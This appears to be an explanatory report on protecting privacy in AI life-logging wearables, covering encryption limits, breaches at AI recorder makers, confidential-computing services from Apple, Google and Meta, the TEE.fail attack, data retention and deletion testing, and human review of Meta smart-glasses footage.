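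Tiptoe's numbers also overstate how well homomorphic encryption would work for a life log, because Tiptoe searches public web pages and only the query is secret, whereas a life log's index is secret too. Leaving the embeddings readable on the server would expose them to the reconstruction attacks that Elaasar and Lopes tested, but encrypting both the index and the query makes each multiplication considerably slower.

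Generating summaries from encrypted data is even less practical. NEXUS ran a version of BERT, a 2018 model with about a tenth as many parameters as the small model Tussa and colleagues put on a phone. A 100-word summary takes about 133 tokens. If each token took as long as one NEXUS pass, the summary would take 83 minutes, although better text generation methods could shorten that. Companies that want to process private data with a large model in the cloud therefore decrypt it inside attested hardware, as Apple does for Siri Recap's summaries.

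### What encryption leaves visible

The company still knows which account uploaded each file, from which device and internet address, and when. Even with Advanced Data Protection on, Apple can decrypt the times when a user created, changed and last viewed each note. It can also see the model and serial number of a backed-up device, the apps included in the backup and the size of each snapshot. If a life log stored every conversation as a separate note, these records could reveal that the wearer talked to somebody at two in the morning and reread the conversation a few hours later.

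Apple can also read many files' checksums, short fingerprints that it uses to avoid storing duplicates. Anyone with a copy of a file can compute the same fingerprint and check whether a user has that file too. This matters little for a wearer's own recordings, which are unique, but it could matter for a leaked document saved in the log. Labyrinth is designed so that Meta can't tell from stored data whether two messages have the same attachment.

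File sizes reveal how much people talked. Labyrinth's original encryption scheme rounds up the length of each message with a method called PADMÉ, which adds at most about 12%. PADMÉ would pad a transcript of 25,000 bytes, or half an hour of talk, to 25,600 bytes. It would do the same to any transcript from 24,577 to 25,600 bytes long, so the padded size still reveals the length of the conversation to within about 75 seconds.

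The phone could collect each day's text into one file, padded to 500 kilobytes, and upload it at the same time every night. The company would then see the same thing whether the wearer had talked all day or sat alone. This would take 183 MB a year instead of 110 MB. The backup could be up to a day old, and an unusually talkative day might still need a second file, which the company would see.

### Exposures at makers of AI recorders

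The exposures that came to light in 2026 mostly involved missing access controls, and none required breaking encryption. Bondu, which makes an AI toy for children, left more than 50,000 chat logs on a web portal that anyone with a Gmail account could open, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Another toymaker, Miko, left thousands of its toys' audio responses to children in a public database, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Maker Exposes Children's Conversations in Data Breach* (2026).

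Strangers got readable data from both companies, so the data wasn't end-to-end encrypted, even if it was encrypted in storage. If the keys had been kept only on each family's devices, the same mistakes would have exposed unreadable files. Miko could also have protected its customers by deleting the audio.

Omi sells a $179 wearable that records conversations continuously. The company tells customers that it encrypts all data at rest and in transit. In April 2026 a security researcher found a master encryption key in Omi's public source code. *Seventeen Vulnerabilities in Omi, Fourteen Days of Silence* (Kazankaya, 2026) explains that the key was the default value in a settings file that people copy when they set up a server. Anyone who kept that default was encrypting their users' conversations with a publicly available key.

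Kazankaya examined only the code, and did not show that Omi's own servers used that key or that anyone stole data. End-to-end encryption would have prevented this weakness, because there would have been no master key to publish. It would have helped less with another flaw the audit found, which could let an attacker run programs on the server. Omi's cloud transcribes and analyses speech in readable form, so such an attacker could copy conversations as they arrived.

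Running the server oneself doesn't remove the danger either. Organisations can host the meeting transcriber Vexa on their own machines, but earlier versions returned the transcript of any meeting without requiring a login, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25058* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws. The entry doesn't report any theft of transcripts. End-to-end encryption would have made them unreadable to a stranger.

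The data exposed at tl;dv, a meeting recorder with more than two million users, was metadata. *Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them* (Heaton, 2026) reports findings by a researcher known as BobDaHacker that any user with a free account could list every meeting on the platform. The 181,874 records contained organisers' email addresses, meeting times and the codes for joining calls. About 1,000 of the meetings were in progress at any moment, and the researcher got into two of them, one with more than 150 participants.

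tl;dv disputes parts of this account. It says that organisers let the researcher in by hand, and that the problem was a new route into the same system after it had closed an earlier one. It also says that the flaw gave no access to recordings or private transcripts, though it could lead to transcripts and notes that customers had made public.

Encrypting the transcripts end to end would not have prevented any of this. tl;dv's servers need a readable joining code to send a recorder into the call, and anyone who got into a live meeting could listen to it directly. The company could have prevented it by letting users retrieve only their own meetings, and could have limited the harm by deleting the codes when calls ended.

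## Processing in the cloud without the operator seeing the data

A server can't summarise an end-to-end encrypted transcript, because a language model needs readable text. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that encryption can protect data at rest and in transit but "does nothing for data in use".

Apple, Google and Meta have each built a service that decrypts requests only inside isolated hardware, where the company says its own staff can't read them. This approach, called *confidential computing*, uses trusted execution environments to isolate the program and attestation to let a phone check which program will receive the data.

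### Why an ordinary cloud promise is hard to check

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the company's service, describes how an honest company can break a promise not to keep data. A software update may add logging that accidentally captures private text. An engineer troubleshooting a load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, may record thousands of those requests. During an outage, administrators often have access to nearly everything on a server, and ransomware gangs try to steal that access.

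The wearer wouldn't notice any of these cases, because a phone normally can't tell which software a server is running. A truthful statement like "we delete your audio after processing" can become false if somebody later changes the software.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a phone uses Apple's Private Cloud Compute to summarise the conversation at the bus stop. The service is expensive to run, so Apple wants to know that a genuine device sent the request, but it doesn't want to learn whose device it was. The phone therefore collects tokens in advance, using a method called a *blind signature*.

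In simplified form, Apple signs a number x by calculating x^d, where d is a secret. Anyone can check the signature with a public number e, because (x^d)^e = x. (The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number.) The phone chooses a token m, disguises it with a random number r, and sends Apple m · r^e. Apple signs the disguised token, and the phone divides the result by r:

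(m · r^e)^d / r = (m^d · r) / r = m^d

The phone now has a valid signature on m, although Apple never saw m. When the phone uses the token, Apple can recognise its own signature but can't tell which device it signed the token for. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the phone first gets a longer-lived token showing that it may use the service, then exchanges this for batches of one-time tokens to use for requests.

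Next the phone needs a server, which Apple calls a node. A load balancer suggests a small set of nodes without receiving the user's identity. Each node has an attestation containing a public key and a fingerprint of the node's software. The phone looks for the fingerprint in a *transparency log*, a public list that Apple can add to but can't secretly edit. If the fingerprint isn't there, the phone doesn't send that node anything.

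The phone encrypts the transcript with a new key, then encrypts that key separately for each node that passed the check, much as it would for the wearer's own devices. Apple's load balancers and gateways forward the request but cannot decrypt it.

The request travels through a relay run by another company. That company can see the phone's IP address but can't decrypt the request, while Apple receives the request without the address. To link a request to an address, someone would have to compromise or recruit both companies.

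After a gateway checks the one-time token, a node decrypts the transcript, runs the model, returns the summary and then deletes the request. The node also encrypts its disk with random keys that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so any text left there by mistake becomes unreadable after the next restart.

The tokens and the relay hide the sender, but they don't remove names from the text. A transcript that mentions Dana's hospital date and the wearer's employer could still identify the wearer to anyone who read it.

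### Apple's five requirements

Apple built the service around five requirements, each of which excludes something that ordinary cloud services do or could do:

| Requirement | Meaning | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The node uses data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterward | Training on transcripts, or saving one to investigate a bug |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, and outsiders can analyse every part that matters | Relying on staff rules, or on a load balancer that can read requests |
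| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way in, even during an outage | Remote control of a node, or loading extra software while it runs |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one user without attacking the whole system | Sending a chosen person's requests to a compromised node |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the nodes run it | Publishing one program and secretly running another |

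Non-targetability is the least familiar of these. Suppose, as an invented example, that the service has 10,000 nodes and each phone encrypts a request so that only ten of them can decrypt it. An attacker who has taken over one node could then decrypt at most about one request in a thousand, and couldn't choose whose.

A life-logging device that sends 20 requests a day makes 7,300 a year, and the compromised node could decrypt about seven of them. Someone who uses the service once a month would probably never be affected. Non-targetability makes it very hard to spy on a particular wearer, but a long-running break-in would probably still expose a few of a heavy user's conversations.

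Verifiable transparency also involves a delay. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates are out. A new version could therefore handle conversations for weeks before outsiders can examine it. The log still prevents Apple from withdrawing that version and denying that it existed.

### What researchers can inspect, and what they found

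Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment that lets anyone with a suitable Mac download, run and modify a release of the software. Apple also publishes source code for some security-critical parts and offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding the most serious attacks. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) includes a report by the auditors Ernst & Young on Apple's controls over preparing the servers, covering May 2025 to April 2026.

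Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered Apple's phone and Mac software to check whether it follows the published design. They confirmed that it uses the Private Cloud Compute protocol, but found that Apple's servers were less strict about tokens than Apple's documents said. The team used the same "one-time" token two to five times. Tokens from another Mac also worked, although Apple said its servers check whether the two kinds of token belong together. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published code.

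These faults would mainly help somebody misuse the service, and none of them let the researchers read another person's request. The researchers also found a problem more relevant to privacy: an extra value stored with each one-time token can show which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by sending all the pieces needed to link requests only to the node that processes the request. An attacker inside that node might still link several conversations to one unnamed wearer.

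The team found that the software chooses between a local model and the cloud in the background. Users had no setting to allow only local models, and the software didn't tell them when it used the cloud. Users can look up past requests in Apple's report, but by then the text has already left the device.

Inspection is also difficult because Apple mostly publishes binaries, the finished programs that computers run. Source code is much easier to read, but people need a way to confirm that it produced the binary on the server. With a *reproducible build*, anyone can compile the same source code and get an identical binary, with the same fingerprint. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds.

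*They don't care about this* (2026) examined 115 projects that use trusted execution environments, interviewed 12 developers, and concluded that reproducible builds are the exception. Without a reproducible build, a researcher has to study the binary itself, which takes far more skill and time.

### Extending the service to Google Cloud

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* then announced that some of the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tasks where a model uses other software, would run on Google Cloud. Apple had developed its newest models with Google, using technology behind Google's Gemini models. The original servers still run alongside Google's, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026).

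The Google machines combine protections from three companies. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the rest of the server. NVIDIA's confidential computing features extend the protection to the graphics processors that run the model. Google's Titan chip checks that the server starts with the right software.

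Apple added two defences against tampered hardware. First, it keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, and it can add entries but can't secretly remove them. Second, the attestation for components that could leak user data must rely on at least two *roots of trust* from independent companies. A root of trust is the chip or key that all later checks depend on, so a stolen Intel key alone shouldn't be enough to make a fake server look genuine.

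Apple's fingerprints cover the server's firmware and host operating system as well as the isolated virtual machine. An ordinary confidential-computing service may leave out the firmware and host operating system. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of this host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Phones still accept only software that Apple has approved.

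Apple said the new servers would reach the full set of protections only gradually during a summer preview. It promised to publish all the binaries, give researchers access to live nodes, and update its security guide later in 2026.

The extension makes it harder for a single dishonest chip maker to defeat the system, but *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) points out that it also makes users depend on additional vendors, firmware and supply chains. Two roots of trust help against a forged attestation, but not against a flaw in any one component that lets an attacker read data on a genuine, approved machine.

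At a conference that month, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level scale for cloud AI. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that level 0 relies on company policy and level 1 on isolated servers with measured software. Level 2 adds public verification and protection against targeting, and level 3 adds defences against tampered hardware and side channels, which are indirect leaks such as timing. Apple wrote the scale, so it naturally suits Apple's service, but it usefully shows that isolated hardware alone provides only part of the protection.

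### Google's and Meta's versions

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. According to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini*, one of its first uses was summarising recordings from the Recorder app on Pixel phones. Life logs need similar processing. Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages.

The table compares the three services. Its details on the other two come from Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026).

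| | Apple | Google, at launch | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | Apple chips; Intel, NVIDIA and Titan chips on Google Cloud | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors |
| Who checks the attestation | The phone, using Apple's public log | Google's internal systems | The phone, using a log run by Cloudflare |
| How it hides the sender | Blind-signed tokens and an outside relay | Anonymous tokens and an outside relay | Anonymous credentials and an outside relay |
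| What outsiders can inspect | All server binaries and some source code | Fingerprints of the binaries; hired auditors saw more | Binaries, if Meta accepts them as eligible researchers |
| What stays private | Most source code and the working models | The binaries themselves | Models and system prompts |
| What users can see | A report of their requests | A network log on Pixel phones | An optional report with the text sent and the attestation |

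The services differ mainly in who checks the server. With Apple's and Meta's services, the user's phone checks it. With Google's, an internal Google system does. Google's phone software contains a fixed public key, and a second internal system uses the matching private key only for servers that the first has approved.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review this design, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, which did not cover the AMD platform or the phone apps. They concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that user data could reach outsiders if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. Google could do this by having its approval system accept a modified server.

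The NCC team considered that power unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that processes readable data could also design it to copy that data. That is a fair point about Google's own AI chips, but a phone that checks a public log makes secret changes to the software harder, and Google's design lacked that protection at launch. At the time, Google published only fingerprints of its binaries, which can show that a program has changed but not what it does. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

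The review also found that the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal a user's identity under some conditions. It rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users hides individual requests.

Meta's weak points are different. Meta acknowledges in its paper that the memory on its graphics processors isn't encrypted, and neither are the links between processors that work together. It argues that the chips' packaging and the speed of the links make eavesdropping difficult.

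Some features can also send text out of the protected environment on purpose. If the model needs current information, it writes a web search and sends it in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits these searches to 100 characters each and five per request, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets users turn them off. But a short search can still reveal private details, as in "Dana hospital visiting hours 14 March", which is 37 characters. A life log that used a similar feature should show the wearer each search before sending it.

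Outside developers can't use Apple's service because Apple doesn't offer them an interface to it. InfoQ reports that Google has released open-source tools for encrypting prompts from a customer's device to a trusted execution environment. A pendant maker could use these tools to build a similar service, but it would still need an outside relay, a public log, and software that researchers can inspect. Without those, buyers can learn very little from the maker's claim that it uses confidential computing.

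### Attestation doesn't cover files nobody measures

An attestation covers only what was included in the fingerprint. If the server loads other files afterward, they can change its behavior without changing the fingerprint.

Auditors found several problems of this kind in Meta's service before its launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one case, the server read a configuration file after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have used the file to load code that copied messages. In another, nothing in the attestation showed that it was recent, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine could have saved its attestation and keys and used them to run a fake server indefinitely.

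Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly. It left eight less serious ones unfixed, with an explanation for each. The audit found mistakes in how Meta had used the technology, rather than a flaw in the idea behind it. But Trail of Bits expects other companies to make the same subtle mistakes, and few start-ups will pay for a review this thorough.

Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes a flaw (CVE-2026-20685) in the software that prepares one of Apple's Private Cloud Compute nodes when it starts. An attacker could use it to place files where they didn't belong and redirect the node's logs to an outside server. Because attestation didn't cover those files, an altered node would have looked the same as a clean one.

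The redirected logs contained information about requests, such as the type of task, the app that sent it and the length of the prompt, but not the prompts themselves. Apple's strict limits on logging evidently helped, because an ordinary server might have logged the full text. If the requests came from a life log, the leaked details could still show how much the people around a device had talked, though not who was wearing it.

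Apple classified the flaw as an information disclosure, fixed it in release 5E290.3 and paid the researcher $150,000, its maximum reward for reaching sensitive user information from a privileged position on the network. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, also lists such a position as a requirement, so the flaw would mainly have been useful to an insider or somebody who had already broken into the data centre. The researcher tested it only in Apple's virtual research environment, and there is no sign that anyone used it on real customers.

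A node could leak data and still pass its attestation, which the design should prevent. In Apple's favor, an outsider found the problem using software and tools that Apple had published. With an ordinary cloud service, nobody outside the company could have inspected the system.

### TEE.fail and attackers who can touch the server

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security firm disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the Intel and AMD server chips that most confidential computing depends on. They placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026).

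The attack worked without breaking the encryption itself. To protect very large memories quickly, these chips encrypt the same value at the same location in the same way each time. Someone who watches for long enough can recognise repeated values and use them to work out a secret, much as a codebreaker might spot the symbol that stands for E by where it keeps appearing.

Chuang and colleagues built such equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date, which let them sign false statements that an unprotected computer was protected. They could also pass NVIDIA's attestation while running work without any protection. They extracted a program's signing key from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

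Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, an update can't change how current chips encrypt memory.

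Schneier answers that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The chip makers haven't broken a promise, because they said in advance that they exclude physical attacks. But companies buy these chips largely to be able to tell customers that not even the operator can see their data, and the operator has physical access to the machines. A service that makes this claim has to add its own protection against physical attacks.

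Two defences limit the damage. First, a phone, or the service it uses, can accept only specific processors known to be in secure data centres, so a key extracted from a second-hand server at home is useless. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines for this reason, and Apple's hardware ledger should have a similar effect. Second, attestation can cover the server's operating system, which an attacker must control to carry out the attack. Apple's attestation does this on Google Cloud, so tampering with the operating system should stop phones from sending data.

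TEE.fail did not test Apple's own chips. Apple's original design still assumes that a skilled attacker might physically extract data from a node. Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server arrives. If an attacker succeeds anyway, non-targetability limits whose data they get.

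Meta counts encrypted memory among its defences against physical attack, but that defence looks weaker now that researchers have extracted a key from AMD's encrypted memory. Meta and Google also rely on guards and locked doors at their data centres. These may work very well against outsiders, but they may not stop the operator, which employs the guards.

The remaining attacker is someone who can tamper with an approved machine inside the data centre and defeat the software checks on it. That could be the operator acting as an organisation, a government that forces the operator to cooperate, or a small group of insiders. TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, so a remote hacker or an employee with only a password can't carry it out.

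### Approved software could still keep data

Even without a bug or a break-in, an approved program could misuse the data it reads, because attestation doesn't check how a program behaves. To show this, Husain and Nguyen built two small servers that processed 27 public-domain photographs. Both passed the same attestation and log checks and returned identical pictures. But one server secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of training data computed from each image, and the researchers could use that data to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the image almost perfectly.

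The reconstruction is less surprising than it sounds, because a colour picture of that size, stored at four bytes per value, also takes up 48 kilobytes. The server had in effect kept a copy in another form. The test used an imitation of Apple's system, and the researchers don't claim that Apple trains on customers' data.

Husain and Nguyen's argument still holds. The checks in their test only confirmed that a program was on the approved list, and both programs were. With Apple's real service, researchers could in principle download the program that keeps data and find the code responsible. The protection therefore depends on skilled people doing this for every important release, which is much harder without the full source code. Husain and Nguyen recommend explicit rules against learning from the data, tight limits on what a server can store or send out, and independent checks of both.

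### Compared with an ordinary promise and with on-device processing

An ordinary cloud company can promise to delete transcripts and keep staff away from them, and many probably keep that promise. But one administrator, stolen password or careless update can break it without anyone outside knowing. InfoQ quotes a practitioner who distinguishes *zero data retention*, where the company keeps no logs, from *zero operator access*, where hardware prevents staff from seeing the data. The practitioner says zero operator access makes it "impossible" for a person to see the data, but TEE.fail shows that this claim is too strong.

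Still, reading users' requests is much harder for the operator of a service like Apple's than for a company bound only by a promise. The operator would have to publish software that exposes them where researchers may find it, exploit a flaw that researchers have missed, or tamper with the hardware. A company bound only by a promise could start training on conversations by changing its software and perhaps a line in its privacy policy. With Private Cloud Compute, the changed software would leave a permanent entry in the public log.

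With on-device processing, the wearer doesn't have to trust a relay, a data centre or a server chip, or rely on someone having inspected the latest software release. The wearer must still trust the phone's maker, who controls the phone's software wherever the data is processed.

Someone who breaks into a phone may get years of one person's life log, while someone who breaks into a cloud node can read passages from many people's conversations for as long as the break-in lasts, but gets no archive if deletion works. Sending a request to the cloud adds the risk of a cloud break-in without removing the risk of a phone break-in, since the log is still on the phone.

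For a summary of an ordinary working day, many wearers will reasonably accept the extra risk of cloud processing in return for a better model. A conversation about a hospital stay might be better summarized on the phone, even if the summary is weaker. A life log could offer a setting that limits recordings of chosen places, people or hours to local models.

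## Limiting how long data is kept and what else it is used for

A wearer who keeps the hospital conversation on the phone still has to decide how long to keep it, as does a company that stores transcripts or backups. The longer the log is kept, the more chances a thief, a partner or a future owner has to read it. As long as a company can read the data, it can also find new uses for it, such as training an AI model.

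### A retention period for each item

Each item in the inventory needs its own retention period, though companies often advertise only one, usually for the audio. A designer sets each period by working out what the wearer uses the item for and when they last need it. For example, a transcript is useful for a few days after the software has summarised it, in case the wearer wants to check a date in the summary that looks wrong.

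Choosing how long to keep summaries is harder. The wearer needs the note about Dana's cat until 14 March, so if the wearer and Dana met at the bus stop in February, a seven-day limit would delete it too early. The software could instead read the date in the note and keep the note until a week after that date.

A starting schedule might look like this:

| Item | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw audio | Under a minute | The device only has to compress or transcribe it |
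| Compressed audio | Until transcription, 24 hours at most | The phone may be out of range for an afternoon |
| Photos | Until software describes them, 24 hours at most | The description replaces them |
| Transcript | 7 days | The wearer can correct the summary |
| Summary | 30 days, or a week after the last date in it if that is later | Promises stay until the wearer has kept them |
| Saved summary | One year, then ask the wearer | The reason for saving it may have gone |
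| Embeddings | As long as the text they index | They can reveal that text |
| Times and places | 24 hours | The summary can include the ones that matter |
| Profile facts, such as "Dana has been ill" | As long as a conversation that supports them | Otherwise the profile outlives its sources |
| Server logs | 14 days, without conversation text | Engineers mostly investigate recent faults |
| Encryption keys | As long as the data they unlock | Destroying them makes leftover copies unreadable |

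A team can adjust these retention periods by measuring how people use the product. The app could record, on the phone, the age of each note it uses to answer the wearer's questions. If nearly all of those notes are less than a month old, the wearer loses little with a 30-day default. This measurement requires only the notes' ages, so the company never has to see their contents.

Deleting transcripts after a week can make the device's answers worse, since Zheng and colleagues got better answers from full text than from condensed versions. A wearer who wants better answers could keep transcripts longer if they stay on the phone.

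### How many conversations a breach exposes

Suppose a device summarises 20 conversations a day and keeps each summary for seven days. An intruder who copies the log gets 7 × 20 = 140 summaries. If the device kept them for a year, the intruder would get 365 × 20 = 7,300, about 52 times as many.

Most products also let the wearer save things, and this changes the result a great deal. A wearer who saves one conversation in ten adds two a day to a collection that never shrinks, which makes 2,190 after three years. In general:

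summaries exposed = n(1 − s)R + nst

Here n is the number of conversations a day, s the share that the wearer saves, R the retention period in days and t the number of days the wearer has used the product. For this wearer, the formula gives 126 unsaved summaries and 2,190 saved ones, a total of 2,316. Saved summaries outnumber unsaved ones after 63 days, and people probably save the conversations that matter most to them. If saved summaries expired after a year unless the wearer renewed them, the total would be at most 856.

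Short retention also helps less if the intruder stays. Someone who goes unnoticed for 30 days gets the 140 old summaries plus 600 new ones, for a total of 740. With a year's retention they would get 7,900, about 11 times as many. For an intruder who takes only the summaries already stored, the ratio is 52. A company that promises short retention therefore still needs to detect break-ins quickly.

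### What deletion has to reach

When a wearer taps "delete", the app may remove the entry from its main database or merely hide it. Either way, a cloud service usually has other copies.

Some copies of a deleted conversation are on replicas, which are live copies of the database on other machines. Replicas normally receive the deletion within seconds, but one that was offline at the time may miss it. Backups keep the conversation longer. If a company deletes conversations after seven days but keeps each nightly backup for 35, the last backup containing a conversation is kept until day 42. For a wearer who records 20 conversations a day, the backups then hold 840 conversations, six times the 140 recorded in seven days.

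Engineers are reluctant to edit backups, because a backup that nobody can alter is a good defence against ransomware. They can instead make a day's entries unreadable by destroying that day's encryption key, as a phone can with a local log, provided the backups don't contain the keys. The company should also keep a list of deleted entries, without their contents, so that it can delete them again if it restores an old backup.

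Software logs are easy to overlook. If a badly formatted transcript crashes the summariser, the error report may include the transcript. The simplest fix is never to write conversation text to these logs.

Embeddings and profiles need a record of the data they came from. Suppose the software infers from two conversations that Dana has been ill, and stores that inference with a list of both conversations. When the wearer deletes one conversation, the software can remove it from the list, and when the list is empty, it can delete the inference. Without the list, the software can't identify which inferences to delete.

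Data is hardest to delete once a model has been trained on it. Training on a conversation slightly changes a huge number of the model's parameters, so there is no single entry to delete, but the model may still be able to repeat the conversation. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from the language model GPT-2, some containing names and phone numbers.

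The surest remedy is to train the model again without the deleted data, which takes a great deal of computing for a large model. A company can reduce the computing needed by splitting its data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion means retraining only one of them. The combined system is usually less accurate than a single model trained on all the data. Keeping life logs out of training altogether is much easier.

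Regulators can require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete the facial recognition models it had built with its customers' pictures.

### Testing that the data is gone

A team can test deletion by planting two sentences that nobody would otherwise say, such as "Marlow Quince is bringing eleven blue kettles to Tilbury", in separate conversations. After a few days, when the overnight jobs and backups have run, it deletes the conversation containing the first sentence, keeps the other, and searches every system for both sentences.

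If the search finds only the second sentence, deletion has worked in that system. If it finds neither, the search is probably faulty, and without the second sentence the team would have mistaken the empty result for successful deletion.

A summary may have rephrased the planted sentence, so the team should search for embeddings close to it as well as for its exact words. The team should also ask the assistant who is bringing kettles, download the account's data, check the screens that support staff and reviewers use, and restore a backup to a test machine. It should then repeat the search after the longest retention period has passed.

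One planted conversation will usually miss a fault that affects few deletions. If deletion fails for a fraction p of conversations, the chance of catching at least one failure with n planted conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one deletion in a hundred, testers who plant and then delete 300 conversations have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. They can produce that many conversations in an afternoon with synthetic voices.

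To test whether a model has memorised its training data, the team can include a recording that contains a random six-digit number, then compare the probability the trained model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to the other possibilities. If the planted number ranks near the top out of a million, the model has memorised it. A low rank is weaker evidence that the model has memorised nothing, since it may have memorised something else.

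Outsiders can't run most of these tests. Theresia Crone, a German activist and law student, says it is very difficult to prove that a company trained AI on a particular person's data (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*).

### What Sama's workers said they saw

Even if footage is completely deleted, people who have already watched it still know what it showed. On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into the people who review footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The Kenya-based freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa worked with them on it, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

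The reviewers were annotators in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company. Annotators label what appears in pictures, video and speech so that an AI model can learn to recognise it. They told the reporters that they had seen bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, quotes one worker as saying, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies." TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* reports that in one clip, a man put his glasses on a bedside table and his wife came in and undressed, apparently unaware of the camera.

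According to Ubergizmo (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that media stays on the device unless the user chooses to share it with Meta AI, the company's assistant. But asking the assistant about something in view can send an image to Meta. The Swedish reporters found that shops gave customers inconsistent answers about whether data left the glasses. They also cited tests showing that many of the AI features need a cloud connection.

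Wearers can also share pictures by accident. An update let ordinary questions, such as "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?", trigger the camera. The virtual-reality news site UploadVR points out that this made the glasses far more likely to take an unintended picture when they falsely detected "Hey Meta". With the Live AI feature, available in the US and Canada, the glasses could also capture video this way.

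### Meta's account of filtering and consent

Meta doesn't dispute that people review the material. It says that it sometimes uses contractors to improve the glasses, that it discloses this in its privacy policy, and that it first filters the data to protect people's privacy. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the company allege that some workers could still see identifiable faces.

Both could be true, because automatic filters make mistakes. A filter that hid 99% of faces would still leave 10,000 visible in a million pictures with one face each. Blurring faces also doesn't hide a bank card, or stop a friend from identifying a naked person by recognising the room.

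It's less clear what wearers agreed to. Gioino says the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) quotes a later, broader statement from Meta: "If you use Meta AI, we may review that data". Under that statement, using the feature is enough, so some wearers may never have made a separate choice about human review, and the woman in the bedroom made no choice about sharing or review.

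The workers' accounts don't show how common intimate footage was, but designers can see the problem without that number, because anyone who wears a camera at home will eventually point it at something private.

### The end of the Sama contract

Meta ended its contract with Sama within two months of the investigation. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they were losing their jobs, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*. Meta said Sama "don't meet our standards" but did not specify which ones. Sama said it was surprised and that Meta had never told it of any failure.

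Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against workers for speaking out. Meta had not responded to the accusation when The Next Web published its report. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a company dropping a supplier after a scandal. Ending one supplier's contract does not end human review, which Meta was still defending in September.

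Sama's confidentiality agreements had discouraged its staff from talking about their work. A company that wants to know when its filters fail needs to encourage annotators to report failures, for example by giving them a button to report an intimate clip and have Meta delete it everywhere.

### The lawsuits

On 4 March 2026, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a proposed class action in a US federal court in California against Meta and Luxottica of America, which make the glasses together. They allege that the companies broke federal and state laws by not disclosing that videos went to Meta's servers and then to a Kenyan subcontractor for labelling. They say this contradicts Meta's advertising, which described the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you".

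Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes a lawsuit in which dozens of consumers accuse Meta of secretly storing private videos to train its models. The plaintiffs amended the complaint on 31 August to add claims for bystanders. In September, more than 70 users sued over intimate footage that they say reached paid reviewers abroad, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026).

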